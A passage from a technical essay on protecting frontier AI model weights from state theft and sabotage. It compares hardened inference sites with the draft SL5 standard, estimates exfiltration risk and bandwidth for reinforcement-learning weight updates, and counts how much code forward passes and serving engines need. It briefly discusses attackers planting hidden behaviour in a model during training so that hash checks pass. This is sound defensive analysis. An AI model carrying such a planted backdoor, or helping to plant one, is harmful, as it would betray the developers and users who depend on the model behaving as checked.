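Hardened inference does even less to protect what a lab's researchers know. In 2024 RAND considered a model's architecture harder to secure than its weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND has since developed a separate framework for protecting algorithmic insights, which lists 44 routes of attack.

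### Whether it would hold

Sceptics doubt that any of this would stop a state that made the theft a priority. RAND defines a top-priority operation as one with resources comparable to about 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and whose knowledge is years ahead of what is public. Such an attacker can tamper with chips before delivery, recruit a technician or measure signals that leak from the hardware, all without breaking a verified protocol. Sceptics therefore think that a file in daily use will not stay secure for long against such an effort, and that the money might be better spent limiting the harm after a theft.

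The usual reply is that SL5 requires only plausible resistance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's cautious definition of a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. A hardened site can meet this definition and still lose its weights to an exceptional attack, but it would be worth building if it forced attackers to use slower, riskier methods.

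This reply answers the demand for a guarantee, but it makes success hard to measure. An ordinary security test cannot imitate a billion-dollar operation. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military cyber units attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. These would be much better than commercial tests, but they would still only partly imitate a campaign that lasts years. Until someone runs such tests on a real site, the word "plausibly" in the definition rests on expert judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. RAND also words its 2026 proposal more confidently than the definition, saying the architecture will "ensure" the confidentiality and integrity of the weights.

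### Whether anyone would adopt it

Some sceptics think the question of effectiveness will never arise, because no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules that SL5 requires. They expect companies to choose something less demanding and call it equivalent. RAND's interviews offer some support for this view, since the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

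Nevo agrees that the market will not deliver SL5. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and one that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. He notes that, at the time he wrote, Google DeepMind's published plans included only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI's published framework committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models.

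RAND's near-term proposal for ordinary labs is far less demanding. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, and RAND considers them feasible within six to 12 months. Confidential computing is spreading faster than the sceptics' argument might suggest. An industry survey reported by VentureBeat found that 18% of organisations used it in production and another 57% were running pilots. But those figures cover confidential computing in general, and adopting it is only one of many steps towards SL5.

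Hardened inference sites are easier to adopt than a plan to secure whole companies. A government could pay for a few and use them for work where it already expects restricted access. RAND has also described ways to extend security further across the industry, including enforced standards for high-risk developers, an authorisation scheme for federal suppliers and certification by an industry consortium.

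However, a few secure sites would protect only the models that run nowhere else. If a lab also serves the same weights to the public from an ordinary data centre, a thief can steal that copy instead. RAND pointed out in 2024 that less secure copies can undo otherwise comprehensive security. The approach therefore suits a model that a government keeps for itself much better than one that millions of people use.

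## The case for protecting training as well

Some people want to protect a model from the first day of its training. The most detailed plan for this is the draft SL5 standard, version 0.1, which Thiergart and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

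### What the draft standard asks for

The draft's main use case is a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a lab increasingly gets its value from the research its models do internally, more than from selling access to them. A foreign state would then have good reason to steal or sabotage a model long before any customer uses it.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with whatever takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Even that schedule may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force writes on its project web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 unless something changes.

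Under the draft, a lab develops its models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network are Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold every system with direct access to the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) all take place there, under strict rules:

- An enclave contains only the minimum necessary software. Nothing runs there until the lab has tested and signed it, so researchers cannot write and run code interactively.
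- Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if every other defence fails.
- Each enclave stays in one building and has no network connection to any other enclave. Staff carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the speed limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs. They suggest reducing that output by removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They have not yet set a figure for the limit.

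The draft is less definite about software, giving no line count for the minimum and no list of programs. It also leaves open whether a lab can guarantee workload integrity, meaning that an intruder on the host machine cannot combine individually approved operations to leak the weights. Possible methods include checking the order of operations and merging them into verified kernels, but Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether these are feasible for training. They are equally unsure about inference, so this uncertainty is not a reason to harden inference alone.

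### The weights exist at the training site first

An inference site receives a copy of weights that already exist somewhere else. A state that cannot break into the inference site can try to steal the weights from the training site instead, and that copy would be just as useful.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a thief has a chance p of stealing the weights from the training site and a chance q of stealing them from each of n inference sites. If these chances are independent, the thief succeeds somewhere with probability

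1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

With illustrative values of p = 20%, q = 10% and ten inference sites, the total is 72%. Hardening the inference sites until q is 1% lowers it to 28%. With a single inference site, the same improvement only lowers the total from 28% to 21%. Securing inference alone cannot bring the total below 20%. In practice the result would be worse, because attackers who give up on the inference sites can put more effort into the training site.

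Training sites are at risk of sabotage as well as theft of the weights. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage would matter even if China had caught up with US labs, because close rivals have strong reasons to slow each other down. Hardened inference does little about sabotage during training. If an attacker plants a hidden behaviour then, the lab will record the hash of the sabotaged weights, and every later check against that hash will pass.

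Research secrets are another target. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a paper from a US think tank, treats data centres for frontier training as a separate class because they hold model weights, algorithms and training data in one place. RAND estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stealing them could save a rival years.

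But secrets are small enough to get out despite a limit on outgoing data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, suggests that protecting secrets from highly capable states could take isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. Secrets are therefore a good reason to protect the training site, but a weaker reason to shrink its software.

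### When hardening inference alone still helps

The case for protecting training sites is weaker for some labs than for others. If a lab trains a model for three months and then serves it for two years, a thief has much longer to steal it from the inference sites than from the training site. Early checkpoints are also worth much less than the finished model. However, a state operation that lasts for years can infiltrate the training site before the run starts, and it needs to copy the finished weights only once.

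A training site has no customers, so it does not have to parse a constant stream of requests from strangers. The draft bans publicly accessible systems from the whole protected network for a similar reason, so a lab that wanted to sell the same model to the public would have to keep a copy outside that network. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at all at SL5. But training sites have their own weaknesses, because they take in huge amounts of outside data and researchers constantly change the code.

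Deleting the training copies would shorten the exposure, but labs often need old checkpoints again. While training its Composer 2 model, for example, the AI programming tools company Cursor went back to a checkpoint from the middle of the first stage to develop extra layers that speed up serving (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

A lab could also do the last part of training inside the hardened site, so that a thief who broke in elsewhere would get only an unfinished model. Composer 2 gives some idea of how much late training can add. Cursor made it by further training Kimi K2.5, another company's open model with 1.04 trillion weights. This raised the score on Cursor's own test from 36.0 to 61.3. On the public Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.5 scored between 47 and 51, depending on who ran the test, and Composer 2 scored 61.7.

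The same example shows the limits of this plan, because Cursor had only somebody else's weights and added the rest itself. A state with good engineers might do the same. The hardened site would also have to run training code, which people who want to harden only inference hope to avoid.

### How reinforcement learning mixes the two

Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and needs no serving engine. Labs now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

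1. The lab chooses a batch of tasks, such as programming problems with tests.
2. A serving engine, often vLLM or SGLang, runs the current model and generates several attempts at each task. Engineers call this stage rollout.
3. A program scores the attempts, for example by running the tests.
4. The trainer compares the attempts, runs forward and backward passes over them and updates the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the serving engine, and the next round begins.

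In a simple version of step 4, G attempts at the same task receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

The trainer updates the weights by

w ← w + η · Σ_i A_i · ∂(log p_i)/∂w

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to attempt i. This makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Once the weights have changed, the old attempts no longer show what the model would do. The engine therefore has to keep generating new ones, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

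Generating the attempts usually takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that for a model with 14 billion weights on 32 GPUs, generation took about 70% of each step, scoring 5% to 13%, and training 21% to 23%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with 32,000 or more.

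Generation takes a much larger share of the time when the attempts are longer. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 23% to 37% of the time in a short first stage, but 81% to 87% in a second stage with longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours in total, about five times as many as all the other training the developers did on top of existing models.

These figures are shares of time, so they overstate the share of arithmetic. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a run in which GPUs spent about half their time waiting for the slowest attempts to finish. Most of the models measured are also much smaller than a frontier model. Still, a site with only training software could not do the part of reinforcement learning that takes the longest.

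### How often the weights move

The trainer typically sends out new weights after every step. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a step took about 8 minutes for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 minutes for one with 30 billion. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 15 to 20 minutes per step for generation alone, for a model with 32 billion. Cursor also updated the weights in its engine after every step, and the engine could switch to the new ones in the middle of an attempt.

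One transfer of a trillion-weight model can take from about a second to an hour and a half. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs over a fast RDMA network, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for existing software. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5 minutes for a full copy sent between two Amazon cloud regions.

Most of a full copy of the weights is redundant, because training and serving software often stores weights as 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to register most of the tiny changes that reinforcement learning makes. In tests on six open models, only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed at each step. NeMo-DCR sends only the changes, which made transfers 12 to 40 times faster even when 3% or 5% of the values changed. Cursor did the same for Composer 2, with updates of only a few gigabytes each.

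Larger models probably have longer steps. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang et al.) estimates that sending only the changes would make a full step 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. This implies the rest of the step takes roughly three hours, so a lab would send about eight updates a day.

### Whether the trainer and the serving engine can sit apart

Small updates let the trainer and the serving engine run in different places. During the Composer 2 run, Fireworks AI, an outside company, generated the attempts for Cursor on clusters in the US and Europe. The clusters downloaded each update from shared cloud storage, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a test of similar updates over the public internet. Such arrangements can save money,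 but they put the newest weights in more places for a thief to attack.

If a lab puts only the serving engine in a hardened site, a thief can still steal the weights from the trainer. The hardened site also has to accept new weights several times a day, so the lab can no longer encrypt one fixed file and block all changes to it. The code that unpacks and writes each update becomes part of group A. NeMo-DCR has about 7,000 lines of Python for the two ends of the transfer, on top of vLLM and a library that converts between the trainer's format and the engine's.

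If the lab hardens both sites and keeps them apart, the trainer's site needs a fast outgoing link for its updates. Eight 5-gigabyte updates would total 40 gigabytes a day. RAND would let 50 gigabytes a month out of an SL5 training network, and the updates would use that up in little more than a day. At 40 gigabytes a day, an attacker who took over the link could send out a trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, in under two weeks. Encryption would keep eavesdroppers from reading the updates, but the limit on outgoing data has to work even after an intruder has beaten the encryption.

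The draft standard rules out such a link by banning network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Presumably each site would run its own trainer and engine, and the copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges. They list distributed training under these conditions as an open question.

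Keeping the trainer and the engine in one enclave is simpler. Some developers already run them close together. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of GPUs with a fast connection between them, and *CTRL* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU runs part of both.

The programs that test the model's attempts can stay outside the enclave. Cursor gives each programming task its own small virtual machine. That machine needs only the text of the model's commands, so it can belong to group C. The text would count toward the enclave's limit on outgoing data, but the model's reasoning, which is often much longer, could stay inside with the trainer.

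### Frequent releases and internal use

Most labs release new versions often and run unfinished ones internally, so it is harder for them to keep training and inference mostly apart than it would be for a lab that trained one model and served it unchanged for years. Cursor, for example, released Composer 2 after Composer 1 and 1.5, and while training Composer 2 it copied checkpoints across regions to separate servers for evaluation.

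The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes one library, built on vLLM, that handles automated evaluations, internal requests, customers' requests and reinforcement learning. A flaw in that library could expose a model in training as well as a released one. RAND's inference sites protect trained models with fixed software, so they are poorly suited to this kind of work. Yet if a lab is automating its research, a state probably wants its internal models most.

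Working in a Weight Enclave would be much slower than engineers are used to. Cursor's training system can load new code while a run continues, whereas code for an enclave needs testing and signing first. The Composer 2 run also used GPUs in three regions, while an enclave has to stay in one building. But the draft lets researchers try out code and use lower-risk models outside the enclaves, so they could submit only finished versions for signing. That would help less with interpretability, since researchers often need to explore one particular model.

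An enclave for reinforcement learning needs code for both training and serving, and the two must produce closely matching results. In models with specialised sub-networks, a small rounding difference can lead the trainer to use different sub-networks from the serving engine. Cursor's engine therefore records which ones it used, and the trainer mostly reuses them. In one low-precision format, replacing exact division with a faster approximation was enough to make training fail after about a hundred steps.

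A lab therefore can't simply combine a small, audited serving engine with whatever training software it already has. Using one small code base for both would avoid some of these mismatches, but that code base would have to work at frontier scale. In 2025 Thiergart listed a "radically complexity-reduced AI training stack" among the open problems for SL5 and asked how to achieve this in one to two years. The draft standard that followed ten months later does not describe such a stack.

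## How much code one forward pass needs

Training and serving both run the forward pass, so all three positions depend on how short that code can be. Karpathy's llama2.c, released in July 2023, is a good program to measure. Its file run.c loads a trained model and generates text for one user on an ordinary processor. Karpathy's README puts the file at about 700 lines. A later walkthrough, *llama2.c*, counts about 973, probably because the file grew. It has since stopped growing, and *awesome-llama*, part of Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, dates the last change to August 2024.

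### What run.c does

run.c implements the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. imi2, in *run.c*, adapts it to Llama 3 and keeps the same structure, so the steps below apply to both.

The program first reads a short header with the model's dimensions. It then has the operating system map the weights file, which makes the file's contents appear in the program's memory without a separate copy. It uses the dimensions to calculate where each matrix begins, but never checks them against the file's length, so a malformed file could make it read outside the mapped memory.

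The tokeniser starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair with the highest score in the vocabulary, until it finds no more pairs to merge. Each token has a row in a table, and that row is the list of numbers x that enters the first layer.

Every layer begins by rescaling x, so that its numbers stay in a manageable range:

x̂_j = g_j · x_j / √(Σ_i x_i² / n + 0.00001)

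Here n is the length of x and each g_j is a weight. The attention step multiplies x̂ by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The program rotates pairs of numbers in q and k by an angle that grows with the token's position in the text, so that a comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. It also splits the lists into parts called heads. Each head, of size d, compares the current query with the key of every token t so far:

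s_t = q · k_t / √d

a_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

o = Σ_t a_t · v_t

The result o is a weighted average of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys match well. The program multiplies o by a fourth matrix and adds the product to x.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so run.c keeps them in its KV cache. This saves computation but costs memory:

bytes = 2 · layers · key-value heads · d · bytes per number · tokens

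For a typical model with 8 billion weights (32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, two bytes per number), this comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. At 32,000 tokens it is about 4 gigabytes, which matches MChorfa's figure in *quant.cpp*.

After attention, the program rescales x again and runs the feed-forward step:

f = W₂ · (silu(W₁x̂) ⊙ W₃x̂), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists element by element. The program adds f to x and moves on to the next layer. After the last one, a final matrix turns x into a score z_i for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities:

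p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature T favours the most likely tokens. The sampler then draws a token at random, usually from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

The file divides up roughly as follows, with comments and blank lines included:

| Part of run.c | Lines (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Data structures, memory and loading | 190 |
| Rescaling, softmax and matrix multiplication | 50 |
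| The layers of the forward pass | 130 |
| Tokeniser | 210 |
| Sampler | 140 |
| Generation loop, chat and command line | 250 |

The arithmetic takes about 180 lines, less than a fifth of the file. Nearly all the running time goes into one function of about 15 lines that multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. Each layer does seven such multiplications, according to Ecosyste.ms' *llama2.c for Dummies*. The tokeniser is longer than all the arithmetic and is the main part that has to parse untrusted text. Running it on another machine, as in Anthropic's design, would move it to group C.

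People have written much shorter programs for GPT-2. Nicholas Carlini wrote one in roughly 3,000 bytes of C, and the one in Diehl's *Transformer Architecture* takes about 100 lines of Python. But Diehl's program calls NumPy, a large array library that would belong to group A because it handles the weights. run.c is a fairer measure because it does its own matrix arithmetic.

### What a current model needs beyond run.c

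Short programs need only modest changes to run the simpler recent models. For example, adriancable's *qwen3.c* is a single-file program, adapted from llama2.c, that runs models such as Qwen3-4B. The strongest models with publicly downloadable weights need several features that run.c lacks.

One is smaller number formats. run.c stores each weight in 32 bits, which in practice limits it to models of about 7 billion weights, according to SourceForge's *llama2.c* (2025). A companion file, runq.c, uses 8-bit integers with shared scale factors. Many large models are now released in small formats. JustVugg's *colibrì*, an engine for large open models, lists Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights as a 1.56-terabyte download, or about 4.5 bits per weight.

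The code to read one such format can be short. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so *dragon.c* (bespoke ontology, 2026) looks up each 8-bit weight in a 256-entry table and multiplies the result by a scale factor shared across a block of 128 by 128 weights.

Most of these models are also mixtures of experts, which, like DeepSeek-V3, send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward steps. A small matrix gives every expert e a score g_e, the program picks the experts with the highest scores, and the output is their weighted sum:

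y = Σ_e g_e · FFN_e(x̂)

Each expert is an ordinary feed-forward step, so the new code mainly has to choose experts and add up their results.

Attention has changed more. In larger Llama 2 models, several query heads share one key and value, which makes the cache up to eight times smaller, and run.c already supports this. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, shrinks the cache further with latent attention. It caches one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, so colibrì stores 576 numbers per token instead of 32,768.

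DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, mixes three attention schemes, according to *DwarfStar 4 (DS4)* (2026), a technical report on an engine for the model. The first two of the model's 43 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The other layers also attend to a compressed history, which has one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in the rest. The layers with one entry for every 4 tokens also need an index to select entries.

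These schemes are harder to implement correctly than their length suggests. When bespoke ontology first wrote latent attention from the published description, its results were off by up to 1.7. The first attempt had missed two scaling factors and a reordering of numbers that were in the model's own code. Adding them reduced the largest error to 0.007. Ecosyste.ms lists a project written in Zig whose file for DeepSeek V4's attention and experts has about 3,000 lines, though the file may rely on array code elsewhere.

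Long texts need compressed attention, which saves memory, and a faster way to read the prompt. At a million tokens, the 8-billion-weight model above would need about 130 gigabytes for its cache. DeepSeek V4 Flash, though far larger, needs about 26 gigabytes.

run.c also reads a prompt one token at a time. Coding tools often begin with a prompt of about 25,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes at 27 tokens a second, the speed at which one laptop engine generates text. The same engine reads long prompts in chunks at about 250 tokens a second and would finish in under two minutes.

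Images require a second network that turns pixels into input for the language model. *ds-ocr* runs one in C, with a standard matrix library and a single-file image parser. A lab that wanted a small trusted code base could parse image files on another machine and send only the pixels, which would keep the parser in group C.

The table gives rough estimates of what each need would add to run.c. They assume one model, with no support for others.

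| Need | Does a top open model need it? | Extra lines (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One or two small number formats | Yes | 100–500 |
| Mixture of experts | Usually | 100–500 |
| Newer attention | Usually | 300–2,500 |
| Long texts | For coding and other long tasks | 200–1,000 |
| Images | Only to accept images | 1,000–3,000 |
| One type of accelerator | For useful speed | 5,000–7,000 |

The accelerator estimate comes from the DeepSeek V4 Flash engine. Batching would add more code, but a forward pass for a single user doesn't need it, so it belongs with serving engines. For a text-only model on an ordinary processor, the first four rows add between 700 and 4,500 lines to the thousand in run.c.

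### ggml and llama.cpp

Most people who run open models on their own computers use much larger software. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. It "was hacked in an evening", according to its original README, which Willison quotes in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026).

llama.cpp is built on ggml, a tensor library that supplies array operations, as PyTorch does for larger systems. llama.cpp adds the model architectures, tokenisers, samplers, cache handling and a server.

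Debian's *README.md* page for llama.cpp build 5882, from mid-2025, lists 189,548 lines of C++, 115,889 of C, 24,977 of Python and 6,050 of Objective-C. With smaller amounts in other languages, the total is about 350,000. This includes everything in the source package, even tests and tools, so the total under the counting rule would be lower.

Much of that size comes from combinations. A compressed format typically stores a block of weights as small integers n_i with a shared scale s, so that each weight is approximately

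w_i ≈ s · n_i

For a model to run quickly, each format needs its own multiplication code for each kind of processor or GPU. Supporting ten formats on five kinds of hardware could take up to 50 versions of that code, while a lab that uses one format on one kind of hardware needs only one.

The GGUF file format is also general. A GGUF file begins with a list of named settings and a list of arrays, and the parser has to handle whatever those lists contain. A flaw in the parser would be in the same process as the weights.

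A build for one model on an ordinary processor would leave out the GPU code, the server, the conversion scripts and the other architectures. Perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 lines would remain, but this is a guess, because Debian's count does not separate these parts. An engine described as "pure C" is not necessarily smaller. MChorfa's quant.cpp has no dependencies but still has 72,000 lines.

### Engines written for one large model

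In 2026 several programmers instead wrote engines that each run a single large model. The best documented is *ds4.c*, by Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created the Redis database. It runs DeepSeek V4 Flash and accepts only model files prepared for it. Compressing the experts to about 2 bits per weight brings the model down to 81 gigabytes. On a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the engine generates about 27 tokens a second after a short prompt.

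ds4 does not link to ggml, but antirez copied or adapted some of ggml's format tables, processor arithmetic and GPU kernels. A lab could do the same with the few pieces that it needs. antirez also tests the engine against the probabilities that DeepSeek's official service returns, which catches errors in the tokeniser and attention before they spoil a long answer.

*DwarfStar 4 (DS4)* gives the engine's size in May 2026:

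| Part of ds4 | Lines (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Core engine | 20,000 |
| Apple GPU code | 6,400 |
| Nvidia GPU code | 4,700 |
| Shared GPU header | 700 |
| Web server | 14,700 |
| Coding agent | 7,200 |
| Other (command line, saved caches, tests and so on) | 6,200 |

ds4's own coding agent wrote this report, so its figures deserve some caution. It gives the model 64 experts per layer, for example, while JustVugg gives 256. The size of the core file is plausible, though, since it takes up 808 kilobytes, or about 40 characters a line.

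The core is far longer than the estimates based on the additions to run.c. It also checks the model file, formats conversations, manages work on the GPU, and includes CPU code that antirez uses only for testing. So the lower estimates probably leave out some of what a finished engine needs. The web server and the agent together are larger than the core, but a lab could keep both off the machine that holds the weights.

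ds4 did not stay a one-model engine for long. By late 2026, DwarfStar's *ds4* also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, V4 Pro, several GLM models and a Qwen model. It had gained image input, AMD support and a way to split a model across two Macs over RDMA. tinygrad grew in a similar way. An engine can begin small because it does one job, but its developers need a firm policy to keep it that way.

JustVugg's colibrì avoids some of this growth by giving each model family its own C file, with shared headers for common tasks such as reading weights and splitting text. It can run GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6 Pro and Kimi K3, which are among the strongest open models, without a GPU. It keeps the parts that every token uses in memory and reads experts from disk when the model selects them. Kimi K3 takes about 9.4 seconds per token. GLM-5.2 generates 1.83 tokens a second on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, but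 at most 0.1 on the 25-gigabyte laptop where the project began.

*Flashchat* uses the same method to run a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on a 48-gigabyte MacBook at about 4.4 tokens a second. A more compressed version ran at 5.7, but it broke the structured output that tools rely on.

A lab has enough memory for its own model, so it could leave out the code that hobbyists' engines need for reading experts from disk and for extreme compression. Those engines are therefore a poor guide to the speed a lab would get, but they are useful evidence that a compact program can compute the right answer.

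dragon.c offers the most detailed check of that. bespoke ontology wrote it in one night, by its own account, for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which has 560 billion weights. The method was to compare each operation with a PyTorch reference before writing the next one. In the full run, the five likeliest next tokens matched the reference, with scores within about 0.1.

At one point a whole layer differed from the reference by 3.48. The C code was correct, but the Python tooling had failed to load the matrix that chooses experts, so the reference was wrong. Fixing this reduced the difference to 0.0000019. A mismatch between a small stack and its reference can therefore come from an error in either one.

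At the time of the test, dragon.c handled only about 64 tokens, always picked the most likely token and relied on Python for the tokeniser. The results are self-reported by bespoke ontology. They support the claim that the arithmetic of a very large model fits in a small program, but provide little evidence about long conversations.

### A low and a high count

Running one text-only model of this class for one user on an ordinary processor takes about 2,000 lines of code by a low count and about 22,000 by a high count. The low count includes run.c and roughly the minimum code for small formats, experts, newer attention and longer texts. The high count includes ds4's core, its header and its command-line program. An accelerator backend like ds4's Nvidia code would add about 5,400 lines to either figure. All of these lines belong to group A, except the tokeniser if it runs elsewhere.

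The low count is a calculation, and the high one comes from a program that people use. Both counts apply only if the weights are already in a format the engine can read. llama2.c uses a Python script to convert them from PyTorch's format. Because that script reads every weight, it brings Python and PyTorch into group A even if it runs only once. dragon.c reads the published weights directly, but it still needs a Python script to build an index of their 43,756 arrays first. A lab could avoid needing these scripts by having its training program write the weights in the engine's format.

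Neither count includes the parts of group A beneath the engine: the C library, the library that divides work among processor cores, and the operating system. These programs are short partly because the operating system does some of their work. For example, dragon.c has no code to decide which parts of its 531-gigabyte model to keep in 31 gigabytes of memory, because Linux loads each part when the program needs it and discards others when memory runs low.

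Faults at that level are also beyond the engine's control. In May 2026 antirez warned that running ds4's processor code on a Mac would crash the whole machine, because of a bug in how macOS managed memory that he could not fix from inside his program.

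## What production serving engines add

Programs such as run.c and ds4 answer one person at a time. A company with thousands of customers would waste most of its hardware that way, so it runs a serving engine, which shares one copy of the model among many requests. Widely used engines include vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley; SGLang, which the non-profit LMSYS hosts; and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), a study of public code repositories, found vLLM ahead of the other engines in every topic.

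Each engine's forward pass computes the same thing as a short program's. Some of the surrounding code raises throughput, the total number of tokens the hardware produces per second across all users. Other code adds features customers want, and the rest keeps a group of machines running.

### How large the full engines are

vLLM had 982,271 lines on 30 April 2026, excluding blank lines and comments, according to Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a commercial report written partly by AI. That total includes data files and documentation. The programming languages alone total about 827,000 lines, of which 256,108 appear to be tests, leaving about 570,000 under the counting rule. The true figure is higher because the report has no row for CUDA, the language of many of vLLM's GPU kernels.

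SGLang had nearly 300,000 lines of Python in December 2025, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025), which does not say whether this includes tests. Python makes up only 79% of the code in a copy of SGLang's repository, and most of the rest is Rust, CUDA and C++. TensorRT-LLM does not seem to have a comparable published count. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference on LLMs with TensorRT-LLM, Now Publicly Available* introduced it as a library for compiling and optimising models, but NVIDIA now describes its design as native to PyTorch, so a count of its code has to include PyTorch.

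Dependency counts are less reliable. PT-Edge lists 64 dependencies for SGLang in April 2026 but does not explain how it counted them. Codeego lists only nine direct dependencies for vLLM, which is probably too low because vLLM keeps separate lists for different hardware. Many of vLLM's attention backends wrap outside libraries such as FlashInfer, and *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) points out that vLLM cannot run without such libraries.

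These libraries can also change without warning. The vLLM developers (2026) describe how a test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer released in between. They now lock the versions that their tests use. Before that, a malicious release could have entered the test builds the same way, much as the fake torchtriton package did with PyTorch.

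An audit of a full engine would also go out of date quickly. PT-Edge counted 962 changes to SGLang in 30 days, or about 32 a day.

### Why sharing the weights saves so much

To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read every weight of a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the GPU reads 3.35 terabytes a second, as Nvidia's H100 does:

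70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 s

One user therefore gets a token about every 21 milliseconds, or 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.14 milliseconds. The model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and each weight needs about one multiplication and one addition per token. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, while the GPU reads weights from memory.

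Batching uses that idle time. With 64 users, the GPU reads each weight once for all of them. The arithmetic takes about 9 milliseconds, still less than the 21 needed to read the weights. Each user still gets up to 48 tokens a second, and the GPU produces up to about 3,000 in total. Beyond roughly 150 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches no longer increase the total.

*Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) reports a 24-hour test on a cheaper GPU, which ran a model with about 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, and handled ten requests at a time. The GPU produced 109 tokens a second in total, and each request received 11 to 15. An L20 reads 864 gigabytes a second, and the weights take up at least 35 gigabytes, so a single user could have received at most about 25 tokens a second. Batching therefore raised the total at least fourfold, though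 each user got a slower answer.

Small batches gain less from batching in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the engine has to read many more weights than it would for a single token.

### Continuous batching

The simplest way to batch is to collect some requests, run them together and wait for all of them to finish. Suppose four answers need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps, long enough to generate 4,000 tokens, but the answers need only 1,600.

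Continuous batching avoids this by choosing the batch again before every forward pass. mini-SGLang, a compact version of SGLang, has a scheduler that picks the batch, a KV cache and an engine that runs the model, as khaiwang, in *minisgl walk through*, describes. In outline, the loop works like this:

1. New requests, already split into tokens, join a queue.
2. The scheduler removes finished requests from the batch and frees their part of the KV cache.
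3. It admits waiting requests for as long as there is room in the cache.
4. It cuts long prompts into chunks, so that one user's 25,000-token prompt does not hold up everyone else's next token.
5. The engine runs one forward pass over the whole batch. The requests share the matrix multiplications, but each has its own attention step, because each attends only to its own text.
6. The sampler picks a token for every request that has finished its prompt, and the loop starts again.

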